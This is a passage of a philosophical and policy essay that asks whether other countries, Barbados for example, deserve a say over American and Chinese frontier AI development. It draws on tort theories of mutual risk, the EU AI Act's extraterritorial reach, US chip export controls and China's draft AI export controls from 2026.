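A further difficulty, according to employees of the companies, is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. More than 1,100 of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere, made this point in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the frontier as a whole, and asked the US government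 to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter later reached 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signatories are not a representative sample of the public, and some have a great deal of money at stake, so the letter is better evidence about whether anyone controls the direction of AI development than about what the public wants. If they are right, Americans could halt their own laboratories but not the race, and fear of losing it makes halting far less attractive. A choice made under pressure is still a choice, as when a shop cuts its prices to match a rival. But an enforceable agreement with China would give Americans an option they now lack, and so increase their control over AI.

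### Company heads and their president

At the G7 summit in Évian, France, Altman told the leaders that AI's future must be shaped "by people, democratic institutions and society as a whole", not only by the companies building it. Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) reports that he also asked for an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis. On 23 September, he and Amodei asked the Security Council for safeguards and cooperation, a day after Trump rejected international control of AI at the General Assembly.

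Altman and Amodei asked foreign governments for what the president had just refused, which would be strange if the president spoke for the people and the companies were simply carrying out the people's choice. A defender of that view can explain the request fairly easily, since the two men were arguing for a policy, as any citizen may, and neither claimed authority to make it. But their appearance does show that the companies were not simply following a pace of development that the American government had set.

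Outsiders should be careful about citing Altman and Amodei as allies. Altman proposes a forum where nations would cooperate, but he does not mention a veto. In a closed session at Évian, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly called for a US-led coalition to shape global rules. Either plan might make Barbados safer, but would not necessarily give it a say in AI development.

### China's party-state

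China does better than the United States on authorisation, if permission from the state counts as permission from the people. In 2017 its government published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Since 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before offering the public generative AI services that could influence opinion. The Communist Party can also change policy quickly. In July 2021 it barred firms that tutored children in core school subjects from making a profit, and most of a large industry collapsed within months.

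China does much worse on whether the public knows about risks and can contest them. Censors can remove reports of an accident, no opposition party can campaign on it, and a court is unlikely to stop a programme that the leadership favours. Citizens have some influence when a danger is local and visible. In 2007 residents of Xiamen, a coastal city, marched against a planned chemical plant, and officials moved it to nearby Zhangzhou, where it exploded in 2015. The protest had shifted the danger to other people. A public that can contest only the risks it sees nearby gives foreigners little protection, in China or anywhere else.

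Some liberal theories do not treat the absence of elections as decisive. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that liberal peoples should respect a "decent" society without equal votes if it respects human rights, is not aggressive, and has a consultation system that lets people dissent and requires officials to reply seriously. Beijing does not allow that kind of dissent, so Rawls's standard helps China no more than Stilz's does, and anyone defending China would have to rely on Walzer's presumption of fit.

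Private companies are a smaller problem for the third premise in China than in the United States, because the Chinese state directs them more closely. The larger problem in China is the gap between what the state decides and what its citizens would choose. The government could narrow that gap for AI without holding elections, for instance by publishing incident reports and protecting engineers who criticise safety practices.

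### If nobody chose

Suppose that secret testing of dangerous AI systems in the United States fails most of the criteria for a people's choice. A foreigner who objects to the testing is then not asking Americans to give up something they decided. Anyone defending the testing would have to appeal instead to the company's freedom or the project's benefits, and neither is a claim of self-determination.

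If private companies develop AI without their people's authorisation, that does not by itself give outsiders the right to decide. If a club's treasurer spends its money on fireworks without asking the members, the members may take back control of the money. The neighbours may demand that the fireworks not endanger their homes, but they do not gain votes in the club. Likewise, Barbadians can demand protection from American AI whether or not Americans authorised it, but to claim a vote they need a separate argument, such as the all-affected principle or Young's account of domination.

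A world vote might also give worried Americans the opposite of what they want. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI. Liking AI is different from wanting it faster, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that foreigners would vote for the slowdown that most Americans say they want.

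Outsiders can help a people make a real decision without taking part in it. If an American AI agent entered a foreign health ministry's database, the ministry could publish what happened and give its records to California's lawyers. Foreign governments could offer the United States an agreement that would reduce what it loses by slowing AI development, and let Congress decide whether to accept.

Citizens may need years to regain control over an industry, and a catastrophe in the meantime would make their eventual decision worthless. Outsiders can therefore reasonably claim that the most dangerous work should wait until an accountable American body has examined it and decided whether to allow it. Such a pause would leave the decision with Americans. If they then knowingly approved the work, the third premise would hold, but the defender would still have to show that the danger to other peoples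 did not entitle those peoples to a say.

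## Whether shared risk-taking cancels the complaint

If Chinese officials complained that American AI endangers China, American officials could answer that Chinese AI endangers Americans. On this view, AI development is like driving, where everyone endangers everyone else and no careful driver can object to the others. This reply is one version of the defence's fifth premise, that outsiders get no vote because they impose comparable risks in return. It may work between the two leading AI powers, but most countries build no frontier AI.

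### Pilots and a flooded mine

The best-known theory of mutual risk comes from accident law. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the American legal scholar George Fletcher argued that victims deserve compensation when the risk that injured them was greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they imposed in return. A pilot endangers people on the ground who do not endanger the pilot, so the pilot must pay for damage there even after flying carefully. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally. If they collide, one owes the other compensation only for flying carelessly, because carelessness raises the risk above the level they share.

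Fletcher applied this to an English case in which water from a landowner's new reservoir broke into an old shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The landowner had to pay even though he had not been careless. Fletcher thought the miner would have lost in textile country, where reservoirs were common and neighbours exposed one another to the same danger.

These cases rest on the principle that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else, however useful the risky activity is to society. But the remedy is compensation after an injury rather than a ban, because Fletcher accepts that society may need some people to bear more risk than others. Compensation is little use against a global catastrophe, which might leave nobody to pay. Fletcher calls compensation a "surrogate" for equal security, so where it is impossible, his reasoning arguably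 supports limits on the risk itself, although he did not draw that conclusion.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral reason for Fletcher's test. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity.

### Hansson's fair system

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) restated a stricter condition that he had proposed a year earlier. He begins with a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. The right cannot be absolute, because driving a car slightly endangers everyone in town. It also cannot depend on everyone's actual consent, because each resident could then veto everyone else's cars and heating. Hansson therefore asks when something other than consent can override the right.

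He rejects the usual rule of risk analysis, that a risk is acceptable if the total benefits exceed it, because it allows one person to be endangered for another's profit. Requiring each separate risk to benefit the person exposed to it is too strict, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's car journey. But people can exchange risks, so that each may drive because the others may. They can also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone may live near a factory whose product she never buys, and use a product from another factory that pollutes a stranger's air.

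Even a mutually beneficial exchange can be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and lives only slightly better than it would outside society, while the other class lives in safety and comfort. He concludes that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

On Fletcher's view, equal risks cancel even if the activity benefits nobody, but Hansson would object if two countries exposed each other to equal risks for no benefit. Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and it does not specify how large a fair share is.

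A defender of AI development might argue that different kinds of risk can be exchanged, and that countries without AI endanger Americans in other ways, such as by burning coal. This argument could have some force against a large polluter, but it has none against Barbados, because Americans emit far more carbon dioxide per person than Barbadians do.

### Three countries

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, countries A and B each run an AI programme with a 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and country C runs none. If the two chances are independent, everyone in all three countries faces a 1.99 per cent risk of catastrophe (1 − 0.99 × 0.99).

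Under Fletcher's test, neither A nor B has a complaint against the other, because each imposes the same risk on the other. C bears the same 1.99 per cent risk but imposes none, so it has a complaint against both. Under Hansson's test, C has a complaint unless the programmes belong to a fair arrangement that benefits its people. A and B also have complaints against each other unless they have such an arrangement between themselves. If A and B were the United States and China, about 79 per cent of the world's population would be in C's position.

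Now suppose A's programme carries a 10 per cent risk and B's still carries 1 per cent, which raises everyone's danger to 10.9 per cent. Fletcher would let B complain about A, as a careful driver may complain about a reckless one, but wouldn't let A complain about B. Hansson would probably agree, unless A gave B a much larger share of the benefits. Slavny's test depends partly on how easily A could have made its programme safer. In practice, "you are doing it too" is a good answer only between developers that are about equally careful, and outsiders can't easily check whether they are.

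Suppose instead that the risks are equal, but B started its programme only because it feared falling behind A. Fletcher treats compulsion as a possible excuse. He cites a court that excused a taxi driver who endangered pedestrians by jumping from his moving cab to escape a gunman. An excuse frees the particular defendant from paying but leaves the victim's right intact, and Fletcher suggests that the victims might then have priority in a social insurance scheme. C therefore keeps its complaint, and an international fund might have to meet B's share of any compensation. B's excuse is also weaker than the driver's, because B had time to negotiate.

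B may also have a complaint against A. Fletcher says that the law should treat an excused act as no act, which suggests that B's programme should not count against it if B really was compelled. Slavny's test supports this conclusion more directly, since A could have avoided starting the race. Under Hansson's rule, the answer depends on what B's position is compared with. B may be better off racing than letting A race alone, but worse off than if neither had raced. A system that B joined only to escape something worse is a poor example of one that works to B's advantage.

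### Paying with access, and supplying the race

If A and B gave C cheap access to their AI, Fletcher's verdict would not change, because he compares risks and ignores benefits. At most, A and B could treat the access as advance compensation. Hansson's verdict could change completely. The philosopher Endörfer, discussing compensation for risky activities, notes that prohibiting highly beneficial ones would often sacrifice too much, and expects compensation to be an important part of any compromise.

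If the catastrophe killed one person in ten, a 1.99 per cent chance of it would give each person in C about a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying. If a life is valued at $1 million, access would have to be worth about $2,000 per person to compensate for that risk. American regulators value a life at more than $10 million, which would raise the figure to over $20,000. Better medicine and schooling might be worth that much over a lifetime, so the argument that access compensates for the risk could succeed. But only benefits that depend on the dangerous programmes count. If C could get most of the same benefits from older and safer models, access to the newest ones would compensate for much less of the risk.

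C might also sell A and B what they need. Selling petrol does not make someone a driver, so on Fletcher's test a country that supplies only minerals, as the Congo supplies cobalt, probably keeps its complaint. A supplier that could stop the race has a weaker complaint. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can build. Slavny's first consideration would count against the Taiwanese and Dutch governments if they could have slowed both programmes and chose not to. Hansson would ask whether their people's income from the trade was a fair return for the danger.

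Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, describe how countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil may contribute in less obvious ways, by hosting data centres, providing workers who rate models' answers during training, or having developers who adapt openly published models. Adapting a model is different from supplying inputs, because a developer in C who turned an open model into a dangerous system would be creating a new risk. Rating answers looks much more like ordinary labour. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. It would be strange to say that Kenya lost its complaint because those workers took paid work.

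### Developers live with the danger too

An American company that lost control of an AI system would endanger Americans too, so its defenders might argue that it was treating foreigners no worse than its own neighbours. Fletcher's example of the pilot is a good test of this reply. The pilot of an aircraft may be in more danger than anyone below, but still has to pay for damage on the ground, because the people below do not endanger the pilot.

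Sharing a danger gives a developer a reason to be careful, but the US government's reason may reflect only the roughly 4 per cent of expected deaths that would be American. Americans also receive more of the profits and can vote out the officials who allowed the work. So equal exposure does not make the arrangement equitable in Hansson's sense.

### What the rest of the world receives

Defenders can also reply that everyone gains from AI. Hansson's rule requires that each person exposed to the risk benefit and get a fair share, so a large total gain is not enough. Events in the summer of 2026 showed how little control foreigners had over one of the main benefits, the use of the best models.

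On 2 June Anthropic first gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find flaws in software before attackers do. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce issued the order that led the company to suspend its most advanced models worldwide. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the order applied to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, and covered any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States".

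Fortune (2026) reported that the government feared users could get around the models' safeguards. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026). If the fear was justified, the order may have protected foreigners from attack as well as depriving them of a tool. But weak safeguards are just as dangerous when the users are American, so this reason does not explain why the order applied only to foreigners.

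European leaders discussed the matter at the G7 summit in France that month. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued that sharing was in both sides' interest, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted all countries to have access to the technology's potential. The National reported that the Europeans hoped Washington would treat them as "trusted partners", a status that countries or companies might receive. That would help Germany far more than Barbados, since a list of trusted partners excludes some countries. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping applies to such a list too.

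On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", and four days later it lifted the restrictions on both models. The US government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies and other organisations could use the newest models (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

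An interruption of under three weeks shows that foreigners need another government's permission to benefit from AI, though they are exposed to its risks either way. It doesn't prove that they get nothing, and people in most countries can use ordinary AI services. The defence from shared benefits would be stronger if the United States guaranteed access by treaty, with notice and a right of appeal before any suspension.

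### A third programme

Some of those left out could build frontier AI themselves. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that mid-sized "bridge powers" in Europe and elsewhere build it together. They estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. A country without its own frontier models must either depend on foreign ones or limit its use of AI and grow weaker. No bridge power could easily pay for a lasting frontier programme alone, since the largest computing cluster might cost over $20 billion by 2028. Together they have more resources, including ties to many leading scientists. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

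In *Access is Not Safety*, an August 2026 article from Uppsala University, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also make the case on safety grounds. Access to a finished model gives Sweden no influence over how a company trained or tested it, whereas members of a partnership would help make those decisions. Newer methods let data centres in several countries work on the same training run, though nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising ones at the largest scale. Europe has only about a tenth of the computing capacity the United States has in operation. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also acknowledge that a partnership would not automatically put safety first.

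In the three-country example, a partnership that carried the same 1 per cent risk as each existing programme would raise everyone's total risk from 1.99 to 2.97 per cent. C would also lose its complaint under Fletcher's test, because it would now impose the same risk on A and B that each of them imposes on it. This is awkward for the theory, because it means C can lose its complaint by making the world more dangerous. Countries too poor to join the partnership would have a complaint against three programmes instead of two.

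The proposal looks better if the partnership is much safer than its rivals, or if having their own programme gives its members leverage to negotiate limits for everyone. Hansson's rule can account for both possibilities but would still require the partnership to justify the added risk to the countries outside it.

### A complaint about the race

So far the example has treated each country as a single person, but a citizen of A who opposed its programme has imposed no risk on anybody. Whether she loses her complaint against B depends on the defence's third premise, that a company's decisions are those of its country's people. If nobody in A really chose the programme, most of A's citizens are in the same position as the people of C. A government that answers foreign critics by pointing to their countries' own AI companies must accept that premise for those countries too, and it is doubtful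 for China.

Even if the citizens of both countries did choose their programmes, they may still object to the race. If competition makes each side cut corners and doubles each programme's risk from 1 to 2 per cent, the total risk rises from 1.99 to 3.96 per cent, so almost half of it comes from racing. Neither people gains much in return if each wanted a lead over the other.

Under Fletcher's theory, neither side would owe the other compensation, because the risks remain equal. He allows that careless drivers might owe one another nothing for the carelessness they share. But that would not give them permission to continue, and the police may stop two drunk drivers even if neither owes the other anything. Fletcher's principle also entitles everyone to as much security as all can have at once, and citizens of A and B could both have more if their governments stopped racing. Hansson's rule supports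 the objection more directly, because the race makes everyone less safe and does not work to their advantage.

American and Chinese citizens can therefore reasonably complain to both governments if they refuse a workable agreement to slow down. A government that offered to stop but whose rival refused has a partial answer. The complaint supports a claim to serious negotiations, but it does not by itself give citizens of either country a vote in the other.

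C's complaint does not automatically entitle C to a vote either. Fletcher's remedy is compensation, and Hansson's entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects individual vetoes. But the complaint does defeat the claim that mutual risk-taking leaves outsiders with nothing to object to. The defender would instead have to show that C's exposure is small, or that C has adequate protection and a fair return.

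### Measuring exposure and benefit

The danger that each programme *adds* matters most. If two programmes use the same methods and would fail in the same way, stopping one might hardly reduce the total, and each government could blame the other. In that case, only limits on both would help C. The size of the danger also matters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites forecasting tournaments that used stricter definitions of catastrophe (800 million deaths, for example) and put the chance at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. A defender might plausibly compare AI with the background risks that neighbours ordinarily accept if the chance is at the bottom of that range, but the comparison is much harder to make at the top.

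To assess the benefits, researchers could measure what people in countries that do not develop frontier models gain from them beyond what older models already provide, and how those gains are divided within each country. They could also record how often a foreign government or company interrupts access, and whether users can appeal. Evidence that Kenyans lived noticeably longer because of the newest models, and could rely on keeping access to them, would support the defence more than evidence of Chinese training runs, however many there were.

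## Foreign regulation and export controls as a say over developers

A country with no frontier AI of its own can still influence developers abroad, without a vote in their countries, if it buys enough of their products or makes something they need. The European Union requires developers to meet safety conditions to sell to its market of about 450 million people. The United States has leverage over its Chinese rivals because it controls the supply of the chips they want.

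### What a foreign developer owes in Europe

Article 2 of the EU AI Act extends the law to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act also covers foreign companies that sell nothing in Europe if people there use what their AI systems produce. A Kenyan firm that used an American system to rank job applicants for a German employer would therefore have to comply. The Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. It also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

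The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must produce technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The most powerful models are presumed to pose "systemic risk", which includes loss of control. Their providers must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which may be before training has finished.

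These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office may now demand documents, examine a model and order corrections. In serious cases it may seek a model's withdrawal from the market. It can fine a company €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

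Amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 took effect on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the main changes. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing will apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices from August 2028. The amendments also ban AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) puts the AI Office in sole charge of most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. The amendments mostly relaxed rules about how people use AI inside Europe. They did not change the duties of general-purpose model providers, which are the rules that matter most to a laboratory in California.

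The exemption for testing, which would leave intrusions like those of 2026 uncovered, may be narrower than it looks. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't apply to a model they keep in-house. The Act's preamble exempts a model used for purely internal processes only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company that relied on an unreleased model to run a service it sold in Europe might therefore have to comply.

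### The Brussels effect

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the name "Brussels effect" to the spread of European rules through markets. Companies follow the rules worldwide even though no treaty requires it. Bradford thought this happens when five conditions hold:

- The market is too large to give up.
- Its regulators have the expertise and power to enforce their rules.
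- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- They apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
- Companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to keep several.

When the EU required a common charging port for phones, for example, Apple changed the iPhone's port worldwide in 2023.

The last condition depends on how much each option would cost the developer. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year in Europe, and meeting a European rule there costs $300 million. Making a separate European version would add $200 million, while following the rule everywhere would add $100 million in lost sales elsewhere, so the developer will follow it everywhere. If the rule instead delayed every release and cost $1 billion in sales elsewhere, the developer would make the European version. It would leave Europe only if the cheapest way of complying cost more than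 the $2 billion it earns there.

Frontier AI meets the last condition in some respects. Training a second model just for Europe would be extremely expensive, so a European rule that affects training should also change the model sold elsewhere. A safety test covers the same model wherever the company sells it. But a company can easily switch off a feature in France and leave it on in Japan. Europe should therefore have more influence over how developers build and test a model than over which features they offer elsewhere.

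This kind of influence depends on a country's spending power rather than its exposure to danger. If Barbados closed its market to an American model, the company would lose very little revenue. European rules may make Barbadians safer too, but only as a side effect, since Europeans wrote those rules for themselves.

### What companies have done so far

The clearest effect of European rules has been to keep some products from Europeans. In April 2025, Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models barred companies based in the EU and individuals living there from using the models, although Europeans could still use products that others built with them. Apple launched live translation through its AirPods that September but kept it from EU users until December, blaming the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) points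 to privacy law as another cause of delay, so much of this evidence concerns laws other than the AI Act.

The Act's own influence is easier to see in the voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, but several already had safety policies of their own, so their signatures do not show how much the code changed what they do. It is much harder to find a frontier model that a company retrained or cancelled because of the Act.

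### Washington's objections

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies. Later that month President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign taxes and regulations that burden such companies. In August he threatened to impose tariffs on countries that kept such rules and to limit exports of American chips to them. In December the US trade representative named European companies that could face retaliation, including Mistral and Spotify.

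The American concern about discrimination is reasonable, because a law aimed at the largest developers falls mostly on American companies even if its wording is neutral. The claim that Europe is governing the United States is less convincing, because an American company may still train any model that American law allows and sell it outside Europe.

European companies had also asked for a delay, and the regulation's preamble cites technical standards that were not ready in time, so it would be a mistake to attribute the 2026 amendments to the threats.

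### Chips in other countries' data centres

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers got round this by renting American chips in countries such as Malaysia. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to stop this.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule under which a company needs a licence to export or pass on advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The test is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes earlier guidance that took the same approach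 to sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made equipment, and data centres that switch to Chinese customers after buying their chips. Centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) puts this at roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which is small by the standards of frontier AI. Running at about 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than a year to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A low threshold makes it harder for a customer to spread one large project over many data centres, but it also covers much work unrelated to frontier models.

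Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exclusion. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from using remote access to get round existing controls, and to protect American national security.

American policy allows some chip sales to China. Under the January conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a company could get a licence to sell certain chips to China if it shipped no more than half as many there as to customers in the United States, and if American buyers did not go short. Those conditions protect an American lead, and would make little sense if any Chinese use of the chips were intolerably dangerous.

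### How much the controls slow Chinese developers

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had planned to release a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but may now delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The News International reports that Moonshot also cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

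Another cause, besides the chip rule, is that American companies have become better at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could weaken the effect of the chip controls. Researchers at DeepSeek estimated internally that their lag behind the best American models, then three to six months, could grow to nine months if they lost this method entirely. Z.AI's model was also already late before the new chip rule could have had much effect.

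Many of these figures come from unnamed people who know the companies' plans. A Chinese developer may exaggerate the damage to excuse a late model or win government support, or play it down to reassure investors. The figures for distillation come partly from Anthropic, which reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges in September. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and has campaigned for stricter chip controls. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* is bleaker than the figures justify. If the figures are right, the measures delay Chinese developers by several months but do not stop them.

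### China's draft controls

China, too, proposed new export controls on 16 October 2026. They would add 40 technologies, 23 of them involving AI, to the country's list of restricted and prohibited exports. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

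China's draft export controls would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent the misuse of systems that write malicious software by themselves. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country.

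The draft would give China little influence over OpenAI or Google, which do not depend on Chinese models. It would mainly restrict Chinese companies and their customers. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry had warned regulators that tighter controls could make it harder for Chinese companies to compete abroad.

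### Four questions about each measure

Most of this pressure is probably lawful under the rule against intervention, which leaves states broadly free to choose their trading partners. Whether it respects the self-determination of the people subjected to it is a separate issue, which four questions help to answer.

The EU's law is tied to effects at home, since it applies when a company sells a model in Europe or people there use its output. China's ban on exporting models trained on sensitive data is too, since it protects secrets about Chinese people and institutions. The American rule on rented chips is only partly tied to effects at home. Chinese forces could use rented chips to prepare an attack on Americans, but the rule could equally apply to a Chinese drug company that rents chips to study proteins.

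These rules differ in how far they bind the issuing country's own companies. Mistral has the same duties in Europe as OpenAI, and China's draft restricts Chinese exporters. The American rule is the least even-handed, because it places no limit on what American companies may build with the same chips. If the aim were to prevent loss of control over AI, a rule that slowed only Chinese laboratories would leave out the developers closest to that danger.

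These measures differ in how easily their targets can avoid them. A company that dislikes the EU's conditions can stay out of Europe, as Meta partly did. It may lose a lot of business, but it keeps its technology and its other customers. A Chinese developer that loses access to American chips has few good alternatives, since Chinese factories cannot yet match the best foreign ones. In May 2025 the US government also warned companies about using certain Chinese AI chips. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* recounts that it first said using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke American law, then softened the wording. A country that withholds its own chips and also discourages the use of a rival's is trying to remove the alternatives. Foreigners affected by China's draft have more options, because they can use Chinese models online or buy American ones.

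The EU, China and the United States offer foreigners consultation on these rules but no vote, and consultation is all that Benvenisti's theory would require in most cases. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission published draft guidelines on general-purpose models for public consultation before adopting them. China took comments on its draft until 15 November, though exporters had to register certain transfers from the day it published the draft. The United States is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after its rule took effect. Officials may still change the rule, but by then a data centre in Malaysia may have lost its Chinese customers.

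The EU's law does well on all four questions. Europeans are deciding what may enter their own market, so anyone who objects to the law on grounds of American self-determination has to explain why Europeans lack the same right. The market's size complicates this, because if a company could not survive without European customers, a condition on sales would work much like a veto over what it builds. The remedy is to tie the conditions closely to the danger while leaving Europeans in control of their market.

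The American rule does much worse. It goes beyond refusing to sell chips and restricts whom a Malaysian data centre may serve, in some cases with chips the centre already owns. A seller may fairly attach conditions before a sale, since the buyer can refuse them. Adding conditions afterwards is closer to the pressure on third countries that even a weak right to develop AI rules out.

An American official could reply that denying China chips protects the United States, because a Chinese military with superior AI might one day dominate it. That argument is serious for a country that is behind but weaker for the leader, because a control that widens the American lead also makes the United States more likely to be able to dominate everyone else.

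### Using the measures while claiming the right

The EU can impose its conditions and still claim self-determination, as long as it accepts similar conditions from others. If Kenya required independent tests before a European model could be sold there, the EU could object to a badly designed test but not to Kenya's right to require one.

China has a harder time being consistent. It may keep its own technology at home, but it can't then claim a right to other people's. It also has trouble objecting in principle to rules that reach across borders. Its commerce ministry called the American guidance on Huawei's chips "unilateral bullying". Five months later, in October 2025, China announced controls on rare earths and related goods that applied to transactions outside China, as White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes. It suspended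 them weeks later in exchange for a one-year pause in an American rule, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

Whether the American position is consistent depends on the reason for the chip controls. If the United States merely prefers not to sell, its refusal is consistent with self-determination, but so is a European refusal to buy untested models, which makes American threats of tariffs over European rules hard to defend. If the reason is that Chinese AI endangers Americans, the United States has accepted that a people may act to slow a foreign AI programme that threatens it. Trump then cannot reject international control on the ground that a country's AI programme is nobody else's business. Barbados could give the same reason for wanting to slow an American company, though it makes nothing the company needs and so could not use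 export controls to do it.

American officials could use their control over chips more consistently by letting any developer, American or Chinese, buy them if it admits independent inspectors and keeps to the same safety limits. Any company that refused, including an American one, would lose access. The United States would have to give up some of its lead, which is probably why it has not made the offer.

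## Whether force may be used against another state's AI programme

A government that cannot slow a feared AI programme by withholding chips might consider attacking it. Such an attack would almost always be preventive rather than pre-emptive. Pre-emptive force answers an imminent attack, as when a state bombs enemy aircraft that are about to take off. Preventive force tries to stop a threat that is not yet imminent, such as a training run that might produce a dangerous system next year. Governments have reasons to blur the difference. In 2002 the Bush administration said the United States would act "preemptively" even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. McMahan argues in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that the administration was claiming a right to prevention under a less controversial name.

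### The Charter and the *Caroline*

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether that right begins shortly before the attack.

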